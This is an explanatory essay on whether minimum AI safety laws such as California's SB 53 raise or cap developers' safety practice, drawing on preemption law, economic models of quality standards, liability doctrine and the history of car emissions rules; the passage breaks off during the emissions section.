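# Does minimum AI regulation raise safety standards or cap them?

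## Legal minimums, legal maximums and how standards spread

Governments commonly regulate dangerous products and processes by setting a minimum safety standard that every company must meet and any company may exceed. Limits on car exhaust and factory smoke work this way, and several governments now set minimums for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Some people expect such minimums to make careless companies safer, give other governments a model to copy, and rise over time. Others expect every company, including the careful ones, to do only what the minimum requires.

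Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to write, publish and follow a policy for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded by adopting a new Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal duty and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since 2023, as a voluntary statement of best practice that may go beyond the law. This raises the question of whether companies will do more than the law requires once a safety framework is mandatory.

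A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law sets its own thresholds. California's definitions, which the California Department of Technology must review every year, cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and class those with annual revenue above $500 million as "large" developers. A safety framework is a developer's written policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' frameworks by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that all three set a schedule for testing what a model can do and named conditions under which the company would halt development or deployment. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI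 Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). California therefore largely made compulsory what the leading companies already did.

### Floors and ceilings

A floor is a legal minimum that companies, or the laws of lower governments, may exceed. A ceiling is a legal maximum that lower governments' requirements may not exceed. In the United States, both words usually come up in arguments about preemption, the displacement of state or local law by a higher government's law. Floor preemption displaces only weaker state rules, while ceiling preemption displaces stricter ones as well. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* gives the Clean Air Act as an example of floor preemption: California and Connecticut have set stricter air quality standards than the federal ones, while the federal standards override any state's laxer ones.

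In *Asymmetrical Regulation* (2007), the legal scholar William Buzbee argued that regulatory floors and ceilings differ in kind. A floor guards against too little regulation and a ceiling against too much, but a ceiling is also what he called a "unitary federal choice": a single institution decides, and neither state regulators nor courts hearing injury claims can then reach a different answer. Defenders of ceilings value this because a manufacturer can plan around one settled rule. Buzbee replied that regulators often get things wrong, since legislatures and agencies move slowly, rely on old information and sometimes end up serving the industry they oversee. A state or a jury can make up part of the shortfall when a floor is set too low, but nobody else can when a ceiling is, and the rule may then freeze. In a later chapter, *Federal Floors, Ceilings, and the Benefits of Federalism's Institutional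 Diversity* (2008), he noted that ceilings had been far less common than floors and granted that they are sometimes appropriate. His case rests on how institutions behave in general, so it still needs evidence that ceilings have frozen standards in practice.

European lawyers use different terms for the same distinction. Under minimum harmonisation, an EU law sets a floor, and member states may keep or pass stricter rules, as in much of environmental law. Under full (or maximum) harmonisation, member states may require neither less nor more than the EU rule, apart from some narrow exceptions in the treaties. The AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, belongs mainly to the second type. Its first recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, bars national restrictions on AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article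 in the *Common Market Law Review*, concludes that the Act covers nearly the whole field but places substantive duties on only a fraction of AI systems, and that its deregulatory effect on national law far outweighs the regulation it adds.

Governments that are free to exceed a minimum standard don't always do so. Some member states appear to have made it a policy to write EU environmental rules into national law at the minimum level and no higher. This resembles the worry that companies will meet a minimum standard and stop there.

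A single statute can also set a minimum for one group and a maximum for another. SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lets developers make better disclosures than it requires, which are "encouraged, but not required". But it overrides any law that a California city or county adopted on or after January 1, 2025 on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk.

### Why a minimum might hold companies back

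A legal ceiling limits what governments can require, so a company under a federal ceiling may still test its models for twice as long as the law requires, or hire outside auditors that no statute mentions. Anyone who claims that regulation "caps" safety practice therefore needs to explain why companies that could do more would decide not to.

One possible reason is that companies lose an incentive to improve their safety frameworks. A company with a good framework can use it to stand out among customers, recruits and officials. When the law makes every competitor publish one too, having a framework distinguishes a company less, and the return on improving it may shrink, though the results of economic models of this depend on their assumptions. SB 53 may also discourage companies from promising more, because it is largely a planning law, which makes a company write and follow its own risk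 plan without setting the level of safety. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own framework. The more a company promises, the more it can be fined for, so a cautious lawyer might well advise promising less. Anthropic's two documents are consistent with this, although the company's own explanation is that it wants somewhere to set out what best practice should be, whatever the current rules require. Anthropic also expects the law to have the opposite effect, by preventing developers from quietly abandoning commitments as competition intensifies.

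Companies may also face less legal pressure. If a federal law overrides the stricter rules of a state such as New York, companies no longer have to meet those rules or worry about what the state might do next. Buzbee points out that ceilings sometimes block injury suits as well, which removes another reason for care. A federal floor that doesn't preempt state law can't remove these pressures.

Compliance also takes up some of the limited time of people who work on safety. *From Principles to Rules*, a paper on frontier AI regulation, warns that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly go out of date and lead to box-ticking. It recommends that regulators begin with broad principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, and become more specific as knowledge improves. Without that supervision, a broad principle may require very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes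 that existing AI regulation contains few substantive standards and generally requires companies only to have some kind of safety and security policy, with the level of detail varying by jurisdiction.

These explanations lead to different predictions, so evidence can help distinguish them. If the problem is lost incentive, the best companies should relax their safety efforts even where states remain free to legislate. If it is lost legal pressure, they should do so only after a legal ceiling is imposed or looks likely. If it is diverted attention, the damage should be greatest under the most detailed rules.

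Competition can lower safety practice without any law, which makes it hard to judge a law's effect by comparing practice before and after it. In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that Anthropic cited collective action problems, roughly the difficulty of holding back alone while rivals continue. That reason would have applied just as well without the law, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the change came from competition or from the legal minimum becoming a maximum.

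### How strict rules spread

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel challenged the traditional fear that regulation in an open economy leads to a race to the bottom, in which governments weaken their rules to attract business. He argued that liberal trade policies often strengthen health, safety and environmental standards, a pattern he called the "California effect". A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet that market's rule, and if making one version is cheaper than making two, it will build everything to the strict rule. The process starts with a leading jurisdiction, a government that sets a stricter rule first and whose market is too large for companies to leave. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, the introductory essay to a later volume on the same subject, reports that virtually all scholars who examined the race to the bottom disputed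 it.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended the idea worldwide. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and a 2020 book of the same name, she argued that the EU sets rules for global markets without needing anyone's agreement. She describes two ways a rule spreads. Companies may apply one jurisdiction's rule everywhere because a single product or process is cheaper (spread by company choice, which she calls the *de facto* effect), or other governments may copy the rule into their own law (spread by legislation, the *de jure* effect).

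The first route often leads to the second. Exporters that have paid to meet the strict rule want their domestic rivals to pay too, so they lobby at home for the same law. Often, though, companies follow the foreign rule and the law at home doesn't change. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of her original article, names privacy and food safety as areas where much of global business followed EU rules while American law stayed the same. Governments also copy EU rules for reasons that have little to do with exporters. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford mentions that the rules are precise, detailed and available in many languages, which suits countries whose agencies have less expertise.

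Her theory has five conditions, all of which must hold. The jurisdiction needs a large market. An EU directive on recycling old cars changed what Korean and Japanese manufacturers did, but it hardly affected American carmakers, who sold almost nothing in Europe. The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, which includes the power to punish. The EU, for example, could impose record fines on Microsoft and Intel. It must also want strict rules. Until the 1980s the United States led in consumer and environmental regulation, and European firms adjusted to American standards. The roles then reversed, even though the American market was as large as ever. The target of the rule must be inelastic, meaning it cannot move away to escape the rule. European consumers stay in Europe, whereas a shipping company can sail under another country's flag.

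The last condition is non-divisibility, which Bradford thinks matters most to the theory. A company's production or conduct must be hard to split between markets, for reasons of cost, technology or law. Dow Chemical, for example, decided to make all of its production comply with the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the product. DVDs were divisible, because region codes let film distributors sell different versions in different places. Bradford also treats car emissions as divisible, since manufacturers fit different technology to meet different standards. This complicates the California effect, which is named after the state's car emission rules, because it suggests that legislation did more to spread those rules than the simple version of the theory implies.

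In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expected both routes to operate for parts of the AI Act, which was then still a proposal. They thought much depended on "early forking". If a rule forces a change early in development, a company that wants a non-compliant version for other markets has to maintain two separate lines of technology. On that reasoning, a rule about how developers train or test a model should spread further than a rule about what the finished product shows its users, since a company can switch a label on in one country and off in the next. A safety framework looks hard to confine to one state, such as California, because it governs decisions that a developer makes about a model before anyone there uses it, including how to assess the model's dangers.

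Neither Vogel's theory nor Bradford's shows whether the rule that spreads is a good one. Bradford explicitly leaves aside whether strict standards are efficient or desirable. If the rule only requires companies to have a policy, whatever its content, companies everywhere may adopt one without becoming much safer.

### Four questions for every case

Arguments about minimum standards easily go past each other, because one side has the laggards in mind and the other the leaders. Each case, from car emissions to AI, calls for the same four questions:

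- What happened to the worst companies? A floor exists chiefly for them, and it can fail if nobody enforces it or if they fall outside its thresholds.
- What happened to the best companies? The evidence to look for is over-compliance, performance better than the law requires, and whether it grew or shrank after the rule arrived.
- What happened to the written standard over time? Lawmakers may tighten it, weaken it or leave it alone while the technology moves on.
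- What happened to the law in other places? Other governments may copy the rule, ignore it, or use preemption to get rid of it.

Vermont's law on genetically modified food shows that a state can prompt a national rule and still lose most of its own standard. In 2014 the state passed a law requiring producers to label such food. Less than a month after the requirement took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labelling rules and set a far weaker national standard (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). No other state had a labelling requirement in force, so a state with well under one percent of the American population had prompted a rule for the entire country, which placed some obligation on producers who had labelled nothing. But Vermont's stricter requirement lasted only a few weeks, and the federal law prevented any state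 from restoring it.

Losing Vermont's rule may not have reduced safety. A broad expert consensus held that the foods it covered posed no additional risk, and Fu and Phillips-Robins list the rule's flaws, along with the chance that other states would follow it, among the reasons Congress stepped in. Congress also doesn't always respond to a strict state by removing its rule. When it overrode state limits on car emissions in 1967, it allowed California alone to seek a waiver, and the industry adapted to two standards.

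## What economic models predict when a minimum standard is imposed

In the best-known economic model of minimum standards, from Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991), sellers who already exceed a new standard respond by raising their quality further. This contradicts the worry that a compulsory minimum leaves the best companies with less reason to stand out. Later papers changed Ronnen's assumptions about how firms compete and how many there are. Most of these changes weaken his result, and one reverses it.

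### Ronnen's model

Two firms sell versions of the same product that differ only in quality. Each firm first chooses a quality and pays to develop it, a cost that doesn't depend on how many units it later sells. Once both qualities are known, the firms set prices. All buyers prefer the better product but differ in how much they will pay for it, so one firm sells a high-quality product to the buyers willing to pay the most, and the other sells a cheaper, lower-quality one to some of the rest. Neither firm wants to match the other's quality, because buyers would then choose on price alone, and the price would fall until neither firm recovered its development cost.

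If a law sets a floor a little above the weaker firm's quality, that firm has to improve, which makes the two products more alike. Buyers then switch more readily over small price differences, so price competition gets tougher. The leader already met the floor, but it improves its own product to escape some of this competition. It can't restore the whole gap, because each further improvement costs more than the last. Prices fall relative to quality, more people buy, and everyone who buys chooses a better product than they would have without the floor.

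A worked example shows the rough size of these effects. Buyers' taste for quality, t, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer who pays a price p for quality s gains t × s − p, and buys nothing if neither product offers a gain. Developing quality s costs s²/2, and making each unit costs nothing. The leader's quality is H and the weaker firm's is L.

The way to solve the model is to work backwards from the prices. For any given pair of qualities, the leader charges 2H(H − L)/(4H − L) and its rival charges L(H − L)/(4H − L). Both prices contain the gap H − L, so both shrink towards zero as the products converge. The leader sells to a share 2H/(4H − L) of all potential buyers, which gives it revenue of 4H²(H − L)/(4H − L)². It raises H until a little more quality would add as much to its costs as to its revenue, and that happens when

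4(4H² − 3HL + 2L²) = (4H − L)³.

The weaker firm's condition is H²(4H − 7L) = L(4H − L)³. Solving it together with the leader's condition gives L = 0.048 and H = 0.253. These values match the figures in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006), which compares several models of this kind. If the law sets a floor of 0.08, the weaker firm moves to 0.08 and the leader's condition gives H = 0.260.

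| | No floor | Floor of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker firm's quality | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| Leader's quality | 0.253 | 0.260 |
| Weaker firm's price | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Leader's price | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Share of potential buyers who buy | 79% | 81% |
| Weaker firm's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |
| Leader's profit | 0.024 | 0.019 |

The model predicts that a minimum standard raises the lowest quality by about 66 percent and the highest by only about 2.5 percent. The highest-quality company also loses roughly a fifth of its profit, which gives such a company a reason to oppose a standard it already meets.

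The weaker firm gains from a floor only if the floor is barely above 0.048. At 0.08 it is already worse off, and at about 0.096, twice the quality it would have chosen for itself, its profit falls to zero. Even with Ronnen's assumptions, a floor near this level can give the leader a reason to lower its quality slightly, because the extra competition then drives the weaker firm out of the market. Pezzino credits this finding to the economist Stefan Lutz.

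### Different kinds of competition

Ronnen's leader raises its quality to escape a price war, so this effect should be weaker when competition is gentler. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept the two firms and the development costs but had the firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. Products can then be similar without prices collapsing. With the same tastes and costs as in the worked example, the weaker firm picks a quality of about 0.090 without any law, so a floor of 0.08 would change nothing. A floor slightly above 0.090 still leads the leader to raise its quality, but by less than a third as much as under price competition. Both firms lose profit, and their combined loss is larger than buyers' gain.

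Carlo Scarpa's *Minimum Quality Standards with More Than Two Firms* (1998) returned to price competition and added a third firm. In this model, when a minimum standard forces the lowest-quality firm to improve, the middle firm improves too. This moves it away from the firm below, but it also raises its costs and brings it closer to the firm above. The top firm responds by lowering its quality. Having a closer rival gives it a reason to improve, as in Ronnen's model, but the improvement at the bottom reduces what it can earn from extra quality, and this second effect is larger.

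Pezzino studied the remaining case, three firms that compete on quantity, and found that the top firm's quality rises slightly while the middle firm's falls. The table shows the effect in each case of a floor that just begins to bind. Changes are per unit increase in the lowest quality, and average quality is weighted by sales.

| Market | Top quality | Average quality | Buyers' gains plus firms' profits |
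|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, price competition | +0.14 | +0.43 | Rise |
| Two firms, quantity competition | +0.04 | +0.31 | Fall |
| Three firms, price competition | −0.06 | −0.12 | Fall slightly |
| Three firms, quantity competition | +0.01 | +0.15 | Fall |

The leader's response is small in every row. In Scarpa's case, a minimum standard that raised the lowest quality by 0.01 would lower the highest by about 0.0006, from 0.253. None of these models supports the strong claim that a minimum standard lowers the best firms to that minimum. The leader's quality rises slightly in some models and falls slightly in others, depending on features of the market that a legislator would find hard to observe.

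Buyers gain in all four cases, and the totals fall only where firms lose more than buyers gain. The totals leave out effects on anyone else. Ronnen points out that the case for a minimum is stronger when a buyer's choice of a better product also benefits other people, as it does with safety products. Valletti's result is therefore a weak argument against a safety standard whose main purpose is to protect bystanders.

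### Minimums for only part of a supply chain

In these economic models, each firm makes a finished product, but AI products often pass through at least two companies: a developer that trains a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for something like medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled this arrangement in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* and found that a weak safety minimum can make the final product less safe if it applies only to the specialist.

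A simplified version of their model shows how. Suppose a product with safety level β earns revenue of 2β, which the two companies split equally, and adding an amount x of safety costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 and the product reaches 1.0. The developer earns 1.0 and spends 0.25, leaving 0.75. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.8. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.8, and the developer earns 0.8 without spending anything. This is more than 0.75, so the developer stops investing and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The specialist still makes a small profit and stays in business.

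A separate minimum of 0.5 for the developer would bring the product back to 1.0, and a slightly higher one would raise it above that. In the full model, the companies also bargain over revenue and choose how capable to make the product. Laufer and colleagues found that a minimum for the specialist alone still backfires across a wide range of settings, provided the developer would have invested something in safety anyway and the specialist was making a profit. They also found that well-chosen minimums for both companies can leave both better off, since each can then rely on the other to invest in safety. SB 53 applies to developers, so it avoids this problem, which can arise under laws that regulate only the uses of AI.

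### Companies that act before the rule is final

Companies often see a law coming and try to influence it through their own conduct, rather than waiting to react to a standard as in the models so far. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models an industry that improves voluntarily to prevent legislation. Political action takes time and money, so if companies improve enough by themselves, citizens may gain too little from a law to justify campaigning for it. The paper also tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases where membership increased.

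Lyon's essay *Green firms bearing gifts* (Cato Institute, 2003) gives the example of Responsible Care, the code of conduct that American chemical manufacturers adopted after the Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people in India. Lyon argues that such a voluntary effort is unlikely to hurt the public, because citizens who think it falls short can still press for a law. That argument fails if a federal ceiling bars the states from acting and Congress is unlikely to do more.

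A single leading company may use the same tactic to get a weaker rule. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell modeled a market with two firms in which the better one commits to a quality before the regulator chooses the standard. The regulator then sets a weaker standard, and total welfare falls. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (1998), reported that without this early commitment, a minimum standard leads both firms to improve and raises welfare. Ronnen's model suggests one reason for the difference. Part of the benefit of a higher minimum standard comes from the leader raising its own quality, which it won't do if it has already committed. Lutz and colleagues conclude that long delays after a legislature calls for rules are dangerous because they give companies time to commit.

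An early move can also have the opposite effect and lead to a stricter rule. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production of CFCs, refrigerant chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by 1999. After stronger evidence of the damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont, the largest producer, volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999. In 1990 governments changed the agreement to a full phase-out by 2000. DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes, so the tighter rule hurt its rivals more. Lyon's explanation is that DuPont had shown regulators, more convincingly than any lobbyist could, that a phase-out would cost less than they thought.

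Frontier developers were in a similar position when they published safety frameworks before any law required them. Their frameworks may have led legislators to settle for what the companies already did, or shown them that a requirement was affordable, and the models allow for both.

### The ratchet effect

A company may choose not to show what it can do if regulators will turn current best practice into the next minimum standard. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses this problem in economic planning, where planners routinely base the next target on current performance. An enterprise must weigh the larger reward it earns by doing well now against the harder target it will get later.

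The effect can be large. Suppose an enterprise earns $1 for every unit it produces above its target, and each year the planner raises the target by half of the previous year's excess. One extra unit this year earns $1, but it also raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. If the enterprise discounts future money at 10 percent a year, those later losses come to about 83 cents. The extra unit is then worth about 17 cents, and the enterprise won't produce it if doing so costs more than that.

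Regulators can create the same incentive. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modelled a regulator that announces a standard, watches how much companies innovate to meet it, and then revises it. A monopolist innovates less, hoping for an easier standard. Competing companies also have a reason to innovate more, because a company that can comply cheaply gains when a stricter rule raises its rivals' costs. Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher energy rules. Puller found that this motive can offset some of the harm from holding back, and that a regulator that stays free to revise the standard may get more innovation than one that commits to a standard in advance.

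Experiments also suggest that competition weakens the ratchet. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found that participants held back substantially when no one competed for their work, but hardly at all when there was competition. However, the paper studied employers who raise output requirements for productive workers, and a developer that dislikes its regulator can't switch to another. The risk of looking too capable may remain even in a competitive industry. In *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, Maxwell argues that a company with low compliance costs may prefer to act like its rivals, because doing much more than they do could lead regulators to single it out for strict enforcement later.

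### Liability above the minimum

Injury lawsuits give companies a reason to exceed a minimum standard even if buyers and regulators don't. Under American negligence law, complying with a safety statute is usually evidence of reasonable care but not a full defence, so a jury can still find that a reasonable company would have done more. Some states presume that a manufacturer that followed the rules acted properly, but they often let the injured person rebut that presumption.

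In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. If a $2 million test would remove a 1 percent chance of a $500 million accident, it prevents an average of $5 million in harm, and a company that skips it may be negligent even if no statute requires it. Volden and Wiseman (2012) modelled companies that can ignore, meet or exceed a minimum quality standard that the government can't enforce well. They found that the threat of lawsuits or activist campaigns can complement the standard and discipline companies that the standard alone would not.

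Preemption can remove this pressure, even when Congress appears to have preserved it. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued that the company had been negligent in not installing an airbag. Federal rules for that year required carmakers to put some kind of automatic restraint in a portion of their cars but let them choose the device. The federal statute also said that compliance did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still rejected the claim, five to four. The majority reasoned that regulators had deliberately chosen a gradual introduction and a mix of devices, and that a state-law duty to install airbags would have frustrated that plan. The ruling in effect made the federal minimum a maximum for injury suits of this kind.

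In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court reached the opposite conclusion. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The drug's label, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, warned of the danger but didn't rule the method out. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that the approved label set a maximum standard as well as a minimum. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because federal rules allowed the company to strengthen a warning without waiting for approval and the company was always responsible for its label.

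The two decisions depended on the regulator's aim. In *Geier*, the regulator had wanted companies to have a choice, while the record in *Wyeth* did not show that the FDA had considered and rejected a stronger warning. If a federal AI law let developers choose among several safety methods, they could therefore make the *Geier* argument against injury suits, even if the law's text preserved those suits.

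Liability also works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer that could pay at most $50 billion would weigh its precautions against only a tenth of the harm from a $500 billion disaster. Lawsuits also need survivors who can show what caused their injuries, which may be difficult after a cyberattack or an epidemic that any of several AI systems could have helped cause.

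### Safety that buyers neither see nor pay for

In Ronnen's model, the leading firm improves because its customers pay for better quality. Customers will pay for some kinds of AI safety too. A bank, for example, will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its clients' records. But the bank gets almost no private benefit from a developer's work to stop strangers from using the same model to make a biological weapon, and it can't easily tell how well the developer has done that work.

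If buyers in the worked example place no value on this kind of safety, it still costs s²/2 but no longer affects revenue. Both firms then choose none without a law and exactly the minimum with one. The law raises safety, but nothing in the model rewards either firm for exceeding the minimum. A developer that already does more must have other motives, such as fear of lawsuits or stricter legislation, or the convictions of its founders and staff. Whether it does less once a minimum is imposed depends on how the law affects those motives, which Ronnen's model doesn't cover.

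Customers' concern for safety doesn't help much if they can't check how safe a product is. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the incentive to produce high quality*, studied goods whose quality buyers can't observe before they pay. Firms in such markets keep quality high only if a price premium makes it worthwhile, and competition for customers can eliminate the premium. Tougher competition can therefore lower quality at every firm, whereas in Ronnen's model it leads the top firm to raise quality. A third-party audit might bring a market closer to Ronnen's assumptions by letting customers compare developers, though only for the safety they are willing to pay for.

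Puller's model fits catastrophic risk better because he assumes that buyers are indifferent to the improvement the regulator wants. A leading firm exceeds the current rule when it hopes that doing so will lead to a stricter one that is expensive for its rivals. It therefore has a commercial reason to favour regulation that can tighten over time, and much less reason to stay ahead once a ceiling prevents the rule from getting stricter.

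All of these models also treat quality as a single number that the regulator can measure. That is reasonable for the amount of a pollutant in exhaust gas. Factories under numerical limits have often done better than their permits required. Nobody has a comparable number for the chance that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe. Under a law that requires safety plans, such as SB 53, two developers can both comply while running very different risks. In terms of the worked example, such a law may leave L unchanged.

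## Car emissions: California's standards and federal law, 1967 to 2026

American governments have limited the grams of pollution a car may emit per mile since the 1960s. By 2004, a new car in good working order emitted 95 to 99 percent less pollution per mile than a 1967 model, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), a review Congress requested. For most of those years, California set the stricter limit and the federal government followed. Car emissions are therefore a long test of whether one strict state can raise a national minimum.

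### Two standards instead of fifty

California began regulating car emissions in 1957, almost a decade before the federal government. By 1967 several other states were preparing standards, and carmakers asked Congress for a single national rule. Congress gave them most of what they wanted in Section 209 of the Clean Air Act, which bars states from setting emission standards for new cars. This is ceiling preemption, because the ban includes stricter standards. The same Act leaves states free to set stricter limits on factories. California's members of Congress won an exception for any state that had adopted exhaust standards before March 30, 1966, which only California had done.

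The state needs a federal waiver for each new standard. Since 1977 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had to grant one unless it finds one of three faults:

- California acted arbitrarily in deciding that its standards, taken together, protect the public at least as well as the federal ones.
- The state has no "compelling and extraordinary conditions" that call for separate standards.
- Carmakers can't develop the technology in the time allowed, or only at excessive cost.

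Courts presume that California is right, so its opponents must prove otherwise. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and refused only one request in full, according to a 2026 opinion by the federal judge Beryl Howell in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. But the EPA has often been slow. In August 1990 California asked to require on-board diagnostic systems in cars from model year 1994, and the EPA approved the request in October 1996.

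Section 177, which Congress added in 1977, lets other states adopt California's standards without asking the EPA. Their rules must be identical to California's and give carmakers two years' notice. In 1990 Congress also barred states from doing anything that would force carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the California car and the federal one. A state can therefore choose only between California's standards and the federal ones. A federal appeals court, quoted by the National Research Council, observed that carmakers had feared 51 standards, hoped for one and ended up with two. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards, and states that followed them accounted for 39.7 percent of new car registrations.

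### How California's limits became national

The first federal exhaust limits were largely based on California's. Carlson (2008), in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, counts at least nine later or related rounds of California standards, which the federal government typically followed within a year or two. Between the mid-1960s and 1990, these rounds cut the main pollutants from new cars by more than 90 percent. The usual theory is that active state regulation drives industry to ask Congress for a uniform law. Carlson, a law professor, argues that federal law also influenced California. It gave the state a power that other states lacked and required it to meet national air quality goals, which helped it build the expertise to write ambitious rules.

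California didn't lead everywhere. The National Research Council found that the EPA usually moved first on diesel trucks and off-road diesel engines.

California's low-emission vehicle programme, adopted in 1990, shows how the state's rules could change car technology. It limited the average emissions of the cars each company sold and lowered that limit every year. For one group of smog-forming gases, the average had to fall from 0.25 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003. Companies that beat the average earned credits they could save or sell, so they could make money by doing better than the law required.

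Carmakers said they couldn't meet the limits in the time available. California's regulators expected them to comply by installing electrically heated catalysts, which clean exhaust while an engine is still cold. Instead, carmakers developed catalysts that tolerated more heat and could sit closer to the engine, where they warmed up faster. The National Research Council reports that gasoline cars became cleaner than either industry or government experts had thought possible in 1990.

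The programme's electric car mandate went badly. It required 2 percent of large carmakers' California sales to be zero-emission vehicles in 1998, rising to 10 percent in 2003. In 1990 the regulators expected batteries to add $1,350 to the cost of a car. By 2000 they estimated the extra cost of a freeway-capable electric car at about $20,000. They revised the mandate four times and greatly weakened it. General Motors alone had spent an estimated $1 billion on electric cars. The National Research Council considered the mandate a failure, but also an argument for letting one state take such risks, since the costs fell on a small part of the national market.

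California's unpopular electric car mandate gave other states something to bargain with. In 1991 thirteen northeastern states pledged to adopt California's programme, and within two years New York, Massachusetts and Maine had done so. Carmakers then offered to sell cars in the other 49 states that were cleaner than federal law required, if the northeastern states gave up California's programme, particularly the electric car mandate. The EPA completed this voluntary national programme in early 1998. The cleaner cars reached the Northeast with the 1999 models and the rest of the country with the 2001 models. New York and three other states refused the deal and kept California's rules.

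The cleaner cars that carmakers sold in Ohio in 2001 are the best evidence that California's rules made cars cleaner in other states. No federal requirement can explain them, because Congress had barred the EPA from introducing its next set of limits before model year 2004. Carmakers were heading off stricter state laws, much as companies do in the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett. The threat of such laws was credible because section 177 gave other states the right to copy California's standards.

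Bradford considers car production divisible, meaning that carmakers can build different cars for different markets. They had done so for California for years, but the deal shows that they were willing to spend heavily to avoid it. Cleaner cars spread to the rest of the country because other states could pass the same law as California, and a single production line would not have been enough by itself.

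Federal regulators adopted California's fleet average and its reliance on low-sulphur gasoline for the limits that began with model year 2004. An expert committee of the National Research Council judged that California's programme was the main reason these limits were stricter than they would otherwise have been. Federal clean air targets would also have pushed regulators towards stricter limits.

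### Two agreements on greenhouse gases

In 2002 California passed a law to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The resulting standards, known as the Pavley limits after the bill's sponsor, called for cutting emissions per mile by about 30 percent by 2016 and 45 percent by 2020. Thirteen other states pledged to adopt them. In December 2007 the EPA announced that it would deny the waiver California needed to enforce the standards, and California sued.

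The dispute ended with another national agreement. In May 2009 the Obama administration promised federal standards that would achieve similar cuts, and in return the states agreed to halt their own effort. Carmakers, two of which depended on federal rescue money, also agreed. The federal standards aimed for an average of about 35.5 miles per gallon by model year 2016. Also in 2009, the EPA granted California its waiver, so the state kept its authority.

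The first Trump administration proposed to freeze the standards and revoke California's waiver for greenhouse gases and electric cars. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut the emissions of their new cars nationwide by about 3.7 percent a year through model year 2026. The final federal rule required cuts of 1.5 percent a year. Over five years, the California deal would reduce emissions by about 17 percent and the federal rule by about 7 percent.

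Volvo later joined the four companies in volunteering to exceed the weakened federal minimum. The five also had a commercial motive, because they would have a head start if California won its case or a new president restored the standards. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler defended the weakening and sided with the federal government in court, dropping that position only after the 2020 election. The EPA reinstated California's waiver in 2022.

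### When a stricter state leaves the national average unchanged

A state with stricter standards can make its new cars cleaner without reducing national emissions. Suppose federal law limits a carmaker's new cars to an average of 30 units of emissions per mile, and the carmaker is at that limit. States with 30 percent of its sales then require an average of 20. Cars sold there contribute 0.3 × 20 = 6 units to the carmaker's national average, which leaves 24 for the other 70 percent of sales. The carmaker could let its cars elsewhere average 24 ÷ 0.7 = 34.3 units, which would keep its national average at 30.

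The federal averaging rule lets cars elsewhere get dirtier. If federal law instead held every car to 30 units, they couldn't, and the national average would fall to 27.

*Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009) estimated how much of this "leakage" the Pavley limits would cause. The federal fuel economy standard already set a minimum average for each carmaker, which also limited greenhouse gases because burning a gallon of gasoline releases a nearly fixed amount of carbon dioxide. In the paper's simulation, seven groups of manufacturers choose prices, fuel economy and research spending to maximise profit, while households choose among new and used vehicles. The simulation divides the country into states that adopt the Pavley limits, with 41.5 percent of the car market, and states that don't.

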